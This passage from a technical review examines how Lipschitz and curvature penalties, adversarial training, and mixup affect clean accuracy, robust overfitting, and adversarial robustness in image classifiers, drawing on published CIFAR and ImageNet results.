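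Deep networks make this worse, because nobody can compute their Lipschitz constants exactly. The usual upper bound is the product of the weight matrices' norms. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust*, point out that the error in this bound can grow exponentially with the number of layers, because the product ignores the activation functions. If the factor for each of 28 layers were too large by a factor of two, the product would be about 270 million times too large. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) notes that existing related bounds also usually contain a term exponential in depth.

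Finlay and colleagues prove that when a multiple of the network's Lipschitz constant is added to the training loss, the learned function converges to the solution for the full data distribution as the training set grows. This result does not depend on the network's depth, but the rate of convergence depends on the dimension of the data. In m dimensions, halving the typical distance between neighbouring examples takes about 2ᵐ times as many examples, or about a billion times as many when m is 30. The proof of the rate also requires a modified cross-entropy loss.

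None of these results covers LLR, which controls the loss only within ε of each training image. The bump in the earlier proof could lie entirely outside those regions, where it would change the network's prediction on a new image without affecting either of LLR's penalties.

### What the LLR experiments leave out

Qin and colleagues report test accuracies but no training accuracies, so we can't calculate the generalisation gap. They also didn't train an ordinary network with the same architecture and settings, which would have shown how LLR affects clean accuracy. They measured γ on training images for some networks and on test images for others, so we can't tell whether linearity carries over to new images.

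Their closest evidence is a comparison of search lengths, in which clean accuracy fell as the search became strong enough to produce robustness. This suggests that the regularisation lowers clean accuracy rather than raising it.

### Penalising the slope

Finlay and colleagues directly tested two slope penalties, one on the average length of the input gradient and one on its largest length in each batch. The largest length is a practical substitute for the Lipschitz constant, but it can be a severe underestimate because it is measured only on training images. The researchers trained ResNeXt networks on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation and cutout, which blanks out part of each image. The three settings with both penalties use different penalty weights.

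| Training | Clean test error | Largest gradient on test images | Median length of successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07% | 13.70 | 0.09 |
| One-step adversarial training | 3.87% | 6.27 | 0.19 |
| Average-gradient penalty | 3.58% | 5.22 | 0.30 |
| Both penalties, first setting | 4.13% | 2.14 | 0.31 |
| Both penalties, second setting | 5.37% | 8.93 | 0.48 |
| Both penalties, third setting | 5.98% | 4.87 | 0.52 |

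A network trained with the average-gradient penalty classified 49 more images out of 10,000 correctly than one trained ordinarily. The difference is 1.8 times the standard error for two independent samples, so it could be chance. On CIFAR-100, every penalty slightly increased clean error, from 21.24% with ordinary training to between 21.57% and 22.06%.

The results also don't support a simple link between the Lipschitz constant and accuracy. The network with the smallest maximum gradient, 2.14, was no more accurate than the ordinary one, whose maximum was more than six times as large. Finlay and colleagues conclude that clean error rises as regularisation increases, and present the method mainly as a way to gain robustness while losing little accuracy.

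Smoothing has a clearer benefit when some labels are wrong. Finlay and colleagues corrupted 10% of the labels in a synthetic problem, and the Lipschitz-regularised solution corrected the errors, because fitting an isolated wrong label requires a steep slope around it. Standard image datasets have few wrong labels, which may be one reason the penalties help so little there.

### Low-curvature networks

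*Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, by Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues, introduced the smoother components described earlier, including centered-softplus. Its penalty acts on the activation functions and batch normalisation layers, so it limits curvature throughout the input space, not only near training images. This makes it a better test of the generalisation theory than LLR.

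They measure *normalised curvature*, the norm of the Hessian divided by the length of the input gradient. Doubling the loss doubles both, so the ratio stays the same. A network therefore can't appear more linear just because its loss changes less, as it could with γ.

The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs, with two runs per method. The attacks in the last column have a Euclidean radius of 0.1.

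| Training | Clean accuracy | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.42% | 19.7 | 271 | 37.55% |
| Low-curvature | 77.30% | 22.0 | 70 | 39.72% |
| Slope penalty | 77.20% | 8.9 | 89 | 61.06% |
| Low-curvature and slope penalty | 77.29% | 9.9 | 25 | 63.36% |
| CURE | 76.48% | 8.9 | 116 | 61.28% |
| Adversarial training | 76.96% | 8.0 | 64 | 64.70% |

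Combining the two penalties reduced normalised curvature more than tenfold and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. If excess curvature were an important cause of ordinary overfitting, accuracy should have risen. The attack was very weak (a perturbation at the usual 8/255 can have a length of up to 1.74), so these results don't show how much robustness at that radius would reduce clean accuracy.

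Srinivas and colleagues also found that gradients and Hessians were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images. (Their printed formula can't produce values above 1 when the test value is larger, so they presumably divided by the training value.) The slope penalty made the gradients smaller overall but did not shrink this discrepancy.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from confidence. For the logistic classifier, the slope of the loss is 0.119 per unit of margin at a margin of 2 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. A network that is more confident on its training images will therefore have a much flatter loss there, even if its logits are equally steep everywhere. Confidence barely affects normalised curvature in this example, and the ordinary network's normalised curvature differed by only 2.5% between training and test images.

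*Towards Better Generalization via Distributional Input Projection Network* (2025) returns to the original aim of better generalisation. It proves, for a single layer, that its way of smoothing inputs can lower the Lipschitz constant. It links this to accuracy through an earlier finding that a related measure of instability predicts the generalisation gap. That finding is a correlation, however, and training can make a network much smoother without making it more accurate, as happened with the low-curvature networks.

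Srinivas and colleagues leave tests on small training sets and noisy labels to future work. Smoothing would be most likely to help under those conditions.

### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training has its own overfitting problem, which is much larger than the effects above. Rice and colleagues found that the decline they saw on CIFAR-10 also occurs on other datasets. At a radius of 8/255, adversarial accuracy fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

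The first cut in the learning rate briefly improves robustness, and the decline begins shortly afterwards. Smoother learning-rate schedules only smoothed the curve and lowered its peak. Larger networks were more robust but still lost accuracy by the end of training.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, tracked adversarial accuracy on them and kept the best checkpoint, which performed almost as well as the one chosen using the test set. Early stopping also changed the ranking of published methods. On the same architecture and under the same attack, ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% adversarial accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES, which had also relied on an early checkpoint.

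They then tried standard remedies for overfitting on a smaller network:

| Remedy | Best adversarial accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| Extra images, labelled by another network | 59.8% | 52.9% |

When training ran to the end, none of the remedies matched early stopping. Only extra images clearly improved the best checkpoint, and the drop in that row mostly reflects large swings between epochs rather than a steady decline. None of the remedies directly penalises the slope or curvature of the loss around each image, so the experiment does not show whether doing so would help.

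### An explanation based on curvature

Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*, argue that it should. They start from the approximation

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x) + ½ δᵀ∇²ℓ(x)δ

where ∇²ℓ(x) is the Hessian. Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so it minimises the clean loss while also holding down the slope and curvature. Li and Spratling attribute robust overfitting to the clean loss and argue that the implicit control of slope and curvature weakens as training goes on.

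They tested the first part in two ways. In single-step adversarial training, they subtracted a fraction of the clean loss from the objective, and the gap between training and test adversarial loss shrank as the fraction grew. In ordinary training, they added a penalty on the squared input gradient, and a stronger penalty also gave a smaller gap.

These results fit the explanation, but a smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean better robustness. Subtracting the clean loss also trains the network less strongly to classify correctly, so the gap could shrink because the network fits its training images less well. Li and Spratling acknowledge that they haven't explained why minimising the clean loss should cause robust overfitting.

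The second part of their account is a feedback loop:

1. The loss becomes more curved during training.
2. Gradient attacks with a fixed number of steps then find weaker perturbations.
3. Training on weaker perturbations does less to limit slope and curvature.
4. The loss becomes more curved still.

To track step 2, they divided the rise in loss caused by the training attack by the rise caused by 50-step PGD. This ratio fell steadily during training. When they added noise to a network's weights to change its curvature, both FGSM and ten-step PGD did worse on the more curved versions, with a larger drop for FGSM.

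For step 3, they generated strong perturbations and weakened them by shrinking them or reversing the sign of some coordinates. Training a robust network on the weakened perturbations for one epoch raised its curvature. Each step of the loop therefore has some experimental support. The loop resembles the start of catastrophic overfitting, except that multi-step attacks lose only part of their strength, so robustness declines gradually.

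### Testing smoothness penalties against robust overfitting

Li and Spratling's own penalty, AdvLC (adversarial logits consistency), compares the logits for the clean image with those for its adversarial version. It penalises only the largest 10% of the absolute per-class differences in the batch, because penalising tiny differences reduced accuracy for little benefit. Adversarial training already computes the perturbation, so AdvLC needs neither an extra search nor double backpropagation, and it lengthened training by only about 3%.

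They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using a PreActResNet-18, ten-step adversarial training and AutoAttack. Curvature in the table is the sum of the absolute values of the 20 leading Hessian eigenvalues on test images.

| Added to adversarial training | Final clean accuracy | Best adversarial accuracy | Final adversarial accuracy | Final curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.58% | 46.50% | 40.42% | 0.117 |
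| Slope penalty | 83.50% | 46.45% | 41.90% | 0.051 |
| CURE | 82.67% | 46.24% | 42.38% | 0.020 |
| GradAlign | 82.28% | 45.01% | 38.96% | 0.063 |
| AdvLC | 82.23% | 48.73% | 45.11% | 0.033 |
| AdvLC and weight averaging | 82.09% | 50.55% | 49.73% | 0.018 |
| Consistency | 81.95% | 48.11% | 47.66% | 0.026 |
| KDSA | 85.15% | 47.92% | 46.15% | 0.050 |

Without any remedy for robust overfitting, clean accuracy barely changed between the best checkpoint and the end of training, while adversarial accuracy fell by six points. Monitoring only clean accuracy therefore does not reveal robust overfitting.

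AdvLC cuts the fall from 6.1 to 3.6 points. Its final accuracy of 45.11% is below the 46.50% that plain adversarial training reaches with early stopping, so AdvLC doesn't replace early stopping. It is more useful combined with early stopping, where it adds about two points. CURE and the slope penalty also reduce the fall but don't improve the best checkpoint.

GradAlign, which prevents catastrophic overfitting by aligning gradient directions, does little to reduce robust overfitting. Adversarial accuracy fell by 6.1 points with or without it. In single-step training, the fall was 7.1 points with GradAlign and 7.6 without. Li and Spratling suggest that this is because GradAlign does not constrain the length of the gradient, which can keep growing while the direction stays the same. The two kinds of overfitting therefore need different remedies, even though the loss becomes less smooth in both.

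Curvature also doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy. CURE and Consistency end with similarly low curvature, but accuracy falls by 3.9 points with CURE and only 0.5 with Consistency, which trains the network to give similar outputs for adversarial versions of two differently augmented copies of an image. KDSA has more than twice CURE's curvature, but its accuracy falls less than half as much. It trains a network to imitate two others, one trained ordinarily and one adversarially, and is the only method in the table that raises clean accuracy.

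Weight averaging appears to account for much of the best result, since adding it to AdvLC reduces the fall to 0.8 points. Li and Spratling don't report results for weight averaging alone, so it is uncertain how much AdvLC contributes to the combination.

On Tiny-ImageNet, AdvLC raised adversarial accuracy from 19.74% to 22.64% and lowered clean accuracy from 44.71% to 43.93%. Li and Spratling observe that all the smoothness penalties they tested improve robustness but lower clean accuracy, although the final difference on CIFAR-10 is negligible for the slope penalty.

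### Is the trade-off inherent?

Some researchers think that any robust classifier must give up clean accuracy. The best-known argument for this is an example constructed by Tsipras and colleagues, in which one input feature equals the label except for occasional errors, and every other feature is weakly related to the label.

Suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time. The other 3,071 each have a mean of 0.05 for one class and −0.05 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is almost useless alone, but their average identifies the class 99.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.1 moves this average to the opposite class, so a classifier that uses it is almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to rely on the first feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. In this example, neither more data nor better training would remove the conflict between accuracy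 and robustness.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that images from different classes in image datasets are much further apart than the attack radius. They measured the largest pixel difference between each training image and its nearest neighbour in another class. In CIFAR-10, the closest such pair differs by 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1 (54/255), nearly seven times the usual attack radius. Distances were at least three times the attack radius in all four datasets, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

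When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust. One such classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible member of each class, divides it by r, and chooses the class with the smallest result. For an unperturbed image, the correct class scores 0 and every other class scores at least 2. A perturbation smaller than r changes each score by less than 1, so the correct class still has the lowest score. Each score changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance near the data, so smoothness and accuracy don't conflict in principle.

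However, this classifier requires every possible image of each class. With only a training set, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is poor at recognising photographs from pixel distances. The proof shows that a good robust classifier exists, but not that it can be learned. Yang and colleagues blame current training methods, which in their experiments either failed to make the network smooth enough or left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and for a method that uses unlabelled images, and improved both clean and adversarial test accuracy.

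Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, attribute more of the problem to limited data. They construct problems in which a perfect robust classifier exists and an ordinary one is easy to learn, but robust learning fails. Each input has many large features, equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign gives the label. The label is also a fixed but arbitrary function of the large features.

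With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier must learn the label for each combination of large features. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and the classifier can only guess on the rest. Averaged over all such problems, no learning algorithm can exceed 50.6% adversarial accuracy.

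They also prove that enough data always solves the problem if some robust classifier exists. But for CIFAR-10-sized images and a radius of 8/255, their guarantee requires a number of examples that is about 3,700 digits long. Like the margin bounds, this worst-case guarantee is far too pessimistic for real images.

Their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 support a milder version of the claim. More training data reliably increased robustness. They also found directions along which the images vary very little but which still allow accurate classification. A robust network can't use those directions, because a small perturbation would overwhelm them, so robust classification is harder even when a solution exists.

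They also found that smoothness does not always prevent overfitting, since networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 could still fit the training set robustly while doing much worse on test images. As the factor L/ρ in the margin bound suggests, a fixed limit on the slope still allows a lot of overfitting when the required margins are small.

Results from the leading CIFAR-10 networks also support the limited-data view. The top RobustBench entry, trained with large amounts of synthetic data, comes within about two points of the clean accuracy of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in Finlay and colleagues' experiments. This doesn't prove that the trade-off would vanish with still more data, because an ordinary network of the same size might also improve if it trained on the same images. But a gap of a few points is much smaller than LLR's 2019 results suggested, and it shrank mainly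 because of data and scale.

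## Linear behaviour between data points: mixup

LLR and related methods constrain the network within a few grey levels of each training image. Mixup instead trains the network on blends of two images, so that its predictions change linearly from one image to the other. Mixup usually improves clean accuracy, which no experiment has shown for LLR, but it gives little protection against multi-step attacks.

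### Blending two images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed drawing two training examples at random and averaging both the inputs and the labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The weight λ (unrelated to the λ in LLR's objective) comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. With α = 1, every weight between 0 and 1 is equally likely. As α approaches 0, nearly all weights are close to 0 or 1, so mixup becomes nearly the same as ordinary training.

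Suppose xᵢ shows a cat, xⱼ shows a dog and λ is 0.7. A red value of 120 in the cat picture and 200 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 200 = 144, and the other 3,071 values change in the same way. The label becomes 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog", so the loss is

−0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(dog)

If the network gives this blend the probabilities from the introduction (70.5% for "cat", 26% for "dog" and 3.5% for "lorry"), the loss is 0.65. The lowest possible loss is 0.61, when the network gives "cat" exactly 70% and "dog" exactly 30%. A network that gives "cat" 99% and "dog" 0.5% has a loss of 1.60, so mixup discourages confident answers between images.

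Mixup encourages a classifier's probabilities, rather than its logits, to be linear between data points. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) illustrates the difference with a small dataset in which a quarter of the examples at x = −1 and three quarters of those at x = 1 are positive. Ordinary logistic regression fits both frequencies exactly, but at x = 0.5 its S-shaped curve gives a probability of 0.634, while the average mixup label there is 0.625. The ordinary solution is therefore not optimal for mixup, even though its logits are linear.

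Ordinary networks are far from linear in this sense. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a network's prediction on a blend of two images and the same blend of its predictions on each image. For four ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-100, the average divergence at λ = 0.5 was between 3.10 and 4.68. For scale, the divergence would be about 3.65 if the blended predictions gave each of the two classes 50% and the prediction on the blended image gave each 1.3%. The most linear of the four networks was also the least accurate, so linearity between images does not by itself indicate a good classifier.

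### A constraint away from the data

Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, explain mixup as a constraint on inputs that are not real examples. They call the set of all valid inputs the data manifold. Every image on it has one correct label, but a half-and-half blend of a cat and a lorry usually lies outside it and has no correct label. Many networks therefore fit the training images equally well while behaving differently elsewhere. Mixup narrows the choice by requiring

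F(λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ) = λF(xᵢ) + (1 − λ)F(xⱼ)

where F(x) is the list of predicted probabilities. Guo and colleagues call this "local linearity" because it applies to particular pairs and a limited range of weights, not because the two images are close together.

Mixup's linearity constraint causes trouble when a blend of two images looks like a real example of another class, a problem that "MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization" calls manifold intrusion. In the paper's MNIST example, a "1" blended equally with a "5" looks like an "8", but its label is half "1" and half "5". The paper proves that when blends of two differently labelled images land on the data manifold, no classifier can satisfy both the linearity constraint and the true labels.

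Suppose an equal blend of a "1" and a "5" is identical to a real "8", and the two appear equally often in training. The average loss is lowest when the network gives "8" a probability of 50% and "1" and "5" 25% each. The loss on the real "8" is then 0.69, however long the network trains. *GenLabel* (2022) proves a similar effect for three points on a line, where a blend of this kind moves the learned boundary from 1/2 to 7/16.

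Guo and colleagues' remedy, AdaMixUp, learns which weights are safe for each pair:

1. An extra network takes two images and outputs an interval of allowed weights.
2. The trainer draws a weight from that interval and blends the images and labels.
3. An "intrusion discriminator", which shares all but its final layers with the classifier, learns to tell blends from original images.
4. The first network learns to choose intervals whose blends the discriminator can recognise, while the classifier trains on both originals and blends.

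(The printed formula for the discriminator's loss lacks a minus sign. Minimising it as written would reward wrong answers.)

| Dataset | Error, ordinary training | Error, mixup | Error, AdaMixUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.52% | 0.57% | 0.49% |
| Fashion (clothing images) | 7.37% | 6.92% | 6.21% |
| SVHN | 4.50% | 3.80% | 3.12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.53% | 4.24% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.6% | 21.14% | 20.97% |
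| CIFAR-10, a fifth of the training images | 7.68% | 7.88% | 6.85% |
| CIFAR-100, a fifth of the training images | 28.47% | 29.39% | 26.72% |
| ImageNet, smaller images | 53.00% | 54.89% | 49.17% |

Plain mixup did worse than ordinary training on four of the eight datasets, and AdaMixUp did best on all eight. Its lead on CIFAR may be partly due to longer training. The CIFAR-10 errors for ordinary training and mixup match those in the original mixup paper to two decimal places, so Guo and colleagues probably took them from there. The networks in that paper trained for 200 epochs, while AdaMixUp trained for 400.

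Intrusion also probably doesn't explain all four failures. A blend of two photographs rarely looks like a third real photograph, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had already found that strong mixing makes networks underfit on ImageNet. The discriminator checks whether an image looks blended, which is only an indirect test for intrusion and favours obvious blends over ones that resemble an original. This may be why the learned weights on CIFAR-10 fell in a narrow range, on average from 0.484 to 0.513. Still, the discriminator helps, since removing it raised the error from 3.52% to 3.83% on CIFAR-10 and from 20.97% to 24.75% on CIFAR-100.

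*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) suggests that harmful conflicts are uncommon. It constructs a dataset on which mixup fails to minimise the ordinary training error, but proves that mixup does minimise it under mild conditions if the classifier is flexible enough.

*Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proposes another remedy, Local Mixup, which relies on the distance between the two images. In Zhang, Cisse and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, however, mixing each image only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours gave a higher error than mixing random pairs (4.98% compared with 4.24%).

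*Manifold Mixup* (2018) blends the signals in a randomly chosen layer of the network instead of the pixels. A survey, *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021), rates it equal to or better than mixup and AdaMixUp.

### Mixup as a penalty on slope and curvature

In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) connect mixup to the penalties in the earlier sections. They start from the fact that cross-entropy is linear in the label. The loss on the cat–dog blend is 0.7 times its loss with the label "cat" plus 0.3 times its loss with the label "dog". Averaged over all pairs, mixup is therefore the same as keeping each image's own label and moving the image part of the way towards another random training image.

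They then expand the loss around the original image x. For a network with two classes, let f(x) be its score, g the predicted probability of the positive class, y the label (0 or 1), x′ the other image and x̄ the average training image. To second order, mixup adds three terms to the ordinary loss:

1. a (g − y) ∇f(x)ᵀ(x̄ − x)
2. ½ b g(1 − g) × the average over x′ of [ ∇f(x)ᵀ(x′ − x) ]²
3. ½ b (g − y) × the average over x′ of (x′ − x)ᵀ∇²f(x)(x′ − x)

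Here a is the average fraction of the way the image moves towards the other image, and b is the average square of that fraction. With α = 1, a is 1/3 and b is 1/6.

Term 2 is a true slope penalty. It is never negative, and it is heaviest in directions in which the training images differ a lot. Term 3 contains the curvature of the score but can be negative, so mixup does not always penalise curvature. In a ReLU network, this term is zero except at the kinks. Term 1 can have either sign. But if the average image is zero and a ReLU network has no constant terms, then for a correctly classified image Term 1 equals a |g − y| |f(x)|, which is never negative. This value is largest when the network gives the correct class a probability of about 78%, and it shrinks towards zero as the network's confidence rises further.

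*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) independently reached a related result. It shows, without an expansion, that mixup is exactly equivalent to ordinary training on transformed examples with zero-mean random noise added to the inputs and labels.

From the three terms, Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove that the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss, for logistic regression and for certain ReLU networks that classify all their training images correctly. The bound covers perturbations up to a radius of

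ε = a × R × c

where c is a lower limit on the root-mean-square input value, and R is the smallest absolute cosine, over the training images, between an image and the gradient of its score.

This radius is probably tiny for real images. Suppose c is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and R is 0.018, a typical cosine between random directions in 3,072 dimensions. With α = 1, the radius is 0.0015, or about 0.4/255. In Zhang, Deng and colleagues' experiment with ten inputs, R reached 0.061 after training, which would give a radius of 1.3/255. They claim robustness only against small attacks, and leave open whether combining mixup with adversarial training would help against multi-step attacks.

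The expansion is also doubtful at the distances mixup uses, since the average move is a third of the way to another image. It closely matched the true mixup loss, but only for logistic regression and a two-layer network on a two-dimensional toy dataset. The generalisation bound covers only generalised linear models and two-layer networks. The theory makes a slope penalty plausible as one reason for mixup's effects, but it doesn't establish how much of the effect on deep image classifiers comes from that penalty.

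### Accuracy on ordinary images

Mixup has much better experimental support as a remedy for ordinary overfitting. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reported these errors on unperturbed images:

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 25.6% | 21.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 19.4% | 17.5% |
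| ImageNet, 90 epochs | ResNet-50 | 23.5% | 23.3% |
| ImageNet, 200 epochs | ResNet-50 | 23.6% | 22.1% |
| ImageNet, 200 epochs | ResNet-101 | 22.0% | 20.8% |

Mixup's gains on CIFAR are larger than any that Finlay and colleagues found with slope penalties. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 needed the longer training run to benefit much from mixup, while the longer run did not improve results with ordinary training.

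Mixup reduces error more than either blending the images or softening the labels alone. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave an error of 5.53% and mixup gave 4.24%. Blending only the images gave 5.17%, and softening only the labels gave 5.25%. Doing both, but softening the labels by a fixed amount, gave 4.98%, so much of mixup's benefit depends on matching the label to the blend.

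Mixup's effect is greatest when training labels are wrong, which is also where smoothing looked most promising in theory. With half of the CIFAR-10 training labels replaced at random, ordinary training ended with a test error of 44.6% and mixup with 12.7%. The ordinary network had memorised almost all the wrong labels, while the mixup network's predictions disagreed with 86% of them.

### Single-step and multi-step attacks

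The robustness results depend heavily on the attack. The table combines ImageNet results for a ResNet-101 at 4/255, from Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, with results for a Wide-ResNet-34-10 from *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). None of these networks was trained on adversarial examples.

| Dataset | FGSM, ordinary | FGSM, mixup | Multi-step, ordinary | Multi-step, mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
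| ImageNet | 9.3% | 24.8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.60% | 21.43% | 0.43% | 6.22% |
| SVHN | 38.78% | 53.64% | 9.78% | 1.36% |

Mixup raises accuracy under FGSM by about 15 to 17 percentage points on all three datasets. It also helps when the attacker has no access to the network and makes adversarial images for a different one. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy on such images from 43.0% to 54.0% for FGSM and from 42.7% to 59.1% for a ten-step attack.

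An attacker with access to the model can overcome mixup's protection by taking a few more steps. On ImageNet, the ten-step attack reduced the mixup network's accuracy to 0.4%, and on SVHN, mixup made the network less robust to PGD. *Manifold Mixup* likewise reports better results under FGSM but no significant improvement under PGD. It explains that blending covers only some of the directions around an image, while a multi-step attack can search many more.

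Soft labels account for much of mixup's gain in accuracy under FGSM. In Wang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, soft labels raised the FGSM accuracy of ordinary training from 4.60% to 16.67%. Mixup had an accuracy of 3.91% without soft labels and 21.14% with them.

The multi-step accuracies from Wang and colleagues may be too high. On CIFAR-100, their mixup network had 15.15% accuracy under PGD but only 7.53% under FGSM, a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues list single-step attacks outperforming multi-step ones as a warning sign.

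### How mixup differs from LLR

| | LLR | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| What becomes linear | The loss for the image's own label | The predicted probabilities |
| Where | In every direction around a training image, as far as the search can tell | Along lines joining pairs of training images |
| Distance | Up to the attack radius, usually 8/255 | The whole way to another image, at least 54/255 between classes in CIFAR-10 |
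| Label | The image's own | A weighted average of two |
| Estimated passes per batch | 11 with two inner steps, 27 with ten | 2, as in ordinary training |

Even along a single line, a network's probabilities can be linear, as mixup asks, while its loss is not. Suppose a network fits mixup perfectly, so that the probability of "cat" falls in a straight line from 1 at the cat picture to 0 at the dog picture. If λ is the cat picture's weight in the mixture, the loss for the label "cat" is −log λ, which is curved. At λ = 0.7 the loss is 0.357, while extending a straight line from the cat picture at its initial slope gives 0.3. Halfway along, the loss is 0.693 and the straight line gives 0.5.

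Within the attack radius, the curvature along this line would hardly matter. If the two pictures differ by at most 200/255 in any value, a perturbation of 8/255 goes only 4% of the way from one to the other, where the gap is less than 0.001. But mixup seldom trains at such short distances. With α = 1, only 8% of the blends of these two pictures are within 8/255 of either one. Mixup also leaves the loss unconstrained in directions that the training images rarely differ in, which an attacker can use. ELLE's three-point penalty also compares a point with two others on a line, but it takes all three from within the attack radius.

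### Does mixup make the loss linear around each image?

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and tracked gradient alignment, the measure that GradAlign is designed to raise. Adding random noise to the training images increased the alignment, but mixup, cutout and CutMix (which pastes a rectangle from one image into another) did not. The pattern was the same in ordinary training.

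At 16/255, they also checked whether each method prevented catastrophic overfitting:

| Added to FGSM training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.42% | 87.82% | 0.00% |
| Mixup | 61.42% | 86.54% | 0.00% |
| CutMix | 70.78% | 72.64% | 0.00% |
| Noise | 59.18% | 36.44% | 29.40% |

Mixup's high accuracy under FGSM here is a symptom of the collapse. These results make it unlikely that mixup improves clean accuracy by making the loss more linear around each image. They also mean that mixup cannot replace GradAlign, ELLE or noise in single-step training. However, gradient alignment ignores the length of the gradient, so the results do not rule out that mixup lowers γ by making the loss change less overall. Niu and colleagues did not measure γ.

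The result was the opposite for robust overfitting, which mixup, cutout and CutMix all reduced in Niu and colleagues' experiments, while noise barely helped. They suggest that blending creates more varied training examples than noise does. This agrees with the explanation that robust overfitting comes from limited data. In Rice and colleagues' comparison, however, mixup still did worse than early stopping. *Interpolated Adversarial Training* (2019) combines mixup with adversarial training by averaging a mixup loss on clean images and a mixup loss on adversarial ones.

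### When mixup helps and when it harms

Recent work confirms the accuracy gains on newer networks. *MergeMix* (2025) reports that mixup raised the ImageNet accuracy of DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, from 75.46% to 78.74%, and that CutMix raised it to 80.16%. Mixup also beat ordinary training when up to 70% of each test image was hidden. Its lead grew from 3.3 percentage points with nothing hidden to 4.9 with 30% hidden, then shrank. With 90% hidden, accuracy was 33.08% with mixup, 34.08% with ordinary training and 39.69% with CutMix.

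Medina and colleagues studied mixup in distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". On CIFAR-100, adding mixup to distillation raised the small network's accuracy from 82.83% to 86.30% with their strongest teacher, and from 79.63% to 81.10% with their weakest. Mixup without a teacher raised accuracy from 79.52% to 81.05%, but this gain is less certain because another table in the paper lists 81.05% as the baseline. The teachers were not trained on blended images, and near λ = 0.5 their predictions mostly reflected confusion about the unfamiliar input. The small networks nevertheless became more linear between images than their teachers.

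Small networks do not always have enough capacity for the extra constraint. On a dataset of spoken commands, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues found that mixup lowered the error of a larger network, VGG-11, from 4.6% to 3.4%, but raised the error of the much smaller LeNet from 10.3% to 11.3%. Longer training with mixup helped on ImageNet, but *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023) warns that too much can make a network worse on new examples.

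Mixup can also make a network forget what it has already learned. *GradMix* (2025) examines networks that learn new classes in stages while rehearsing a few stored examples of the old ones. A training step on one example lowers the loss on the old classes to the extent that the example's weight gradient aligns with the gradient of that loss. If mixing reduces this alignment, the network forgets more than it would have with the original example. GradMix therefore uses gradients to select which examples to mix.
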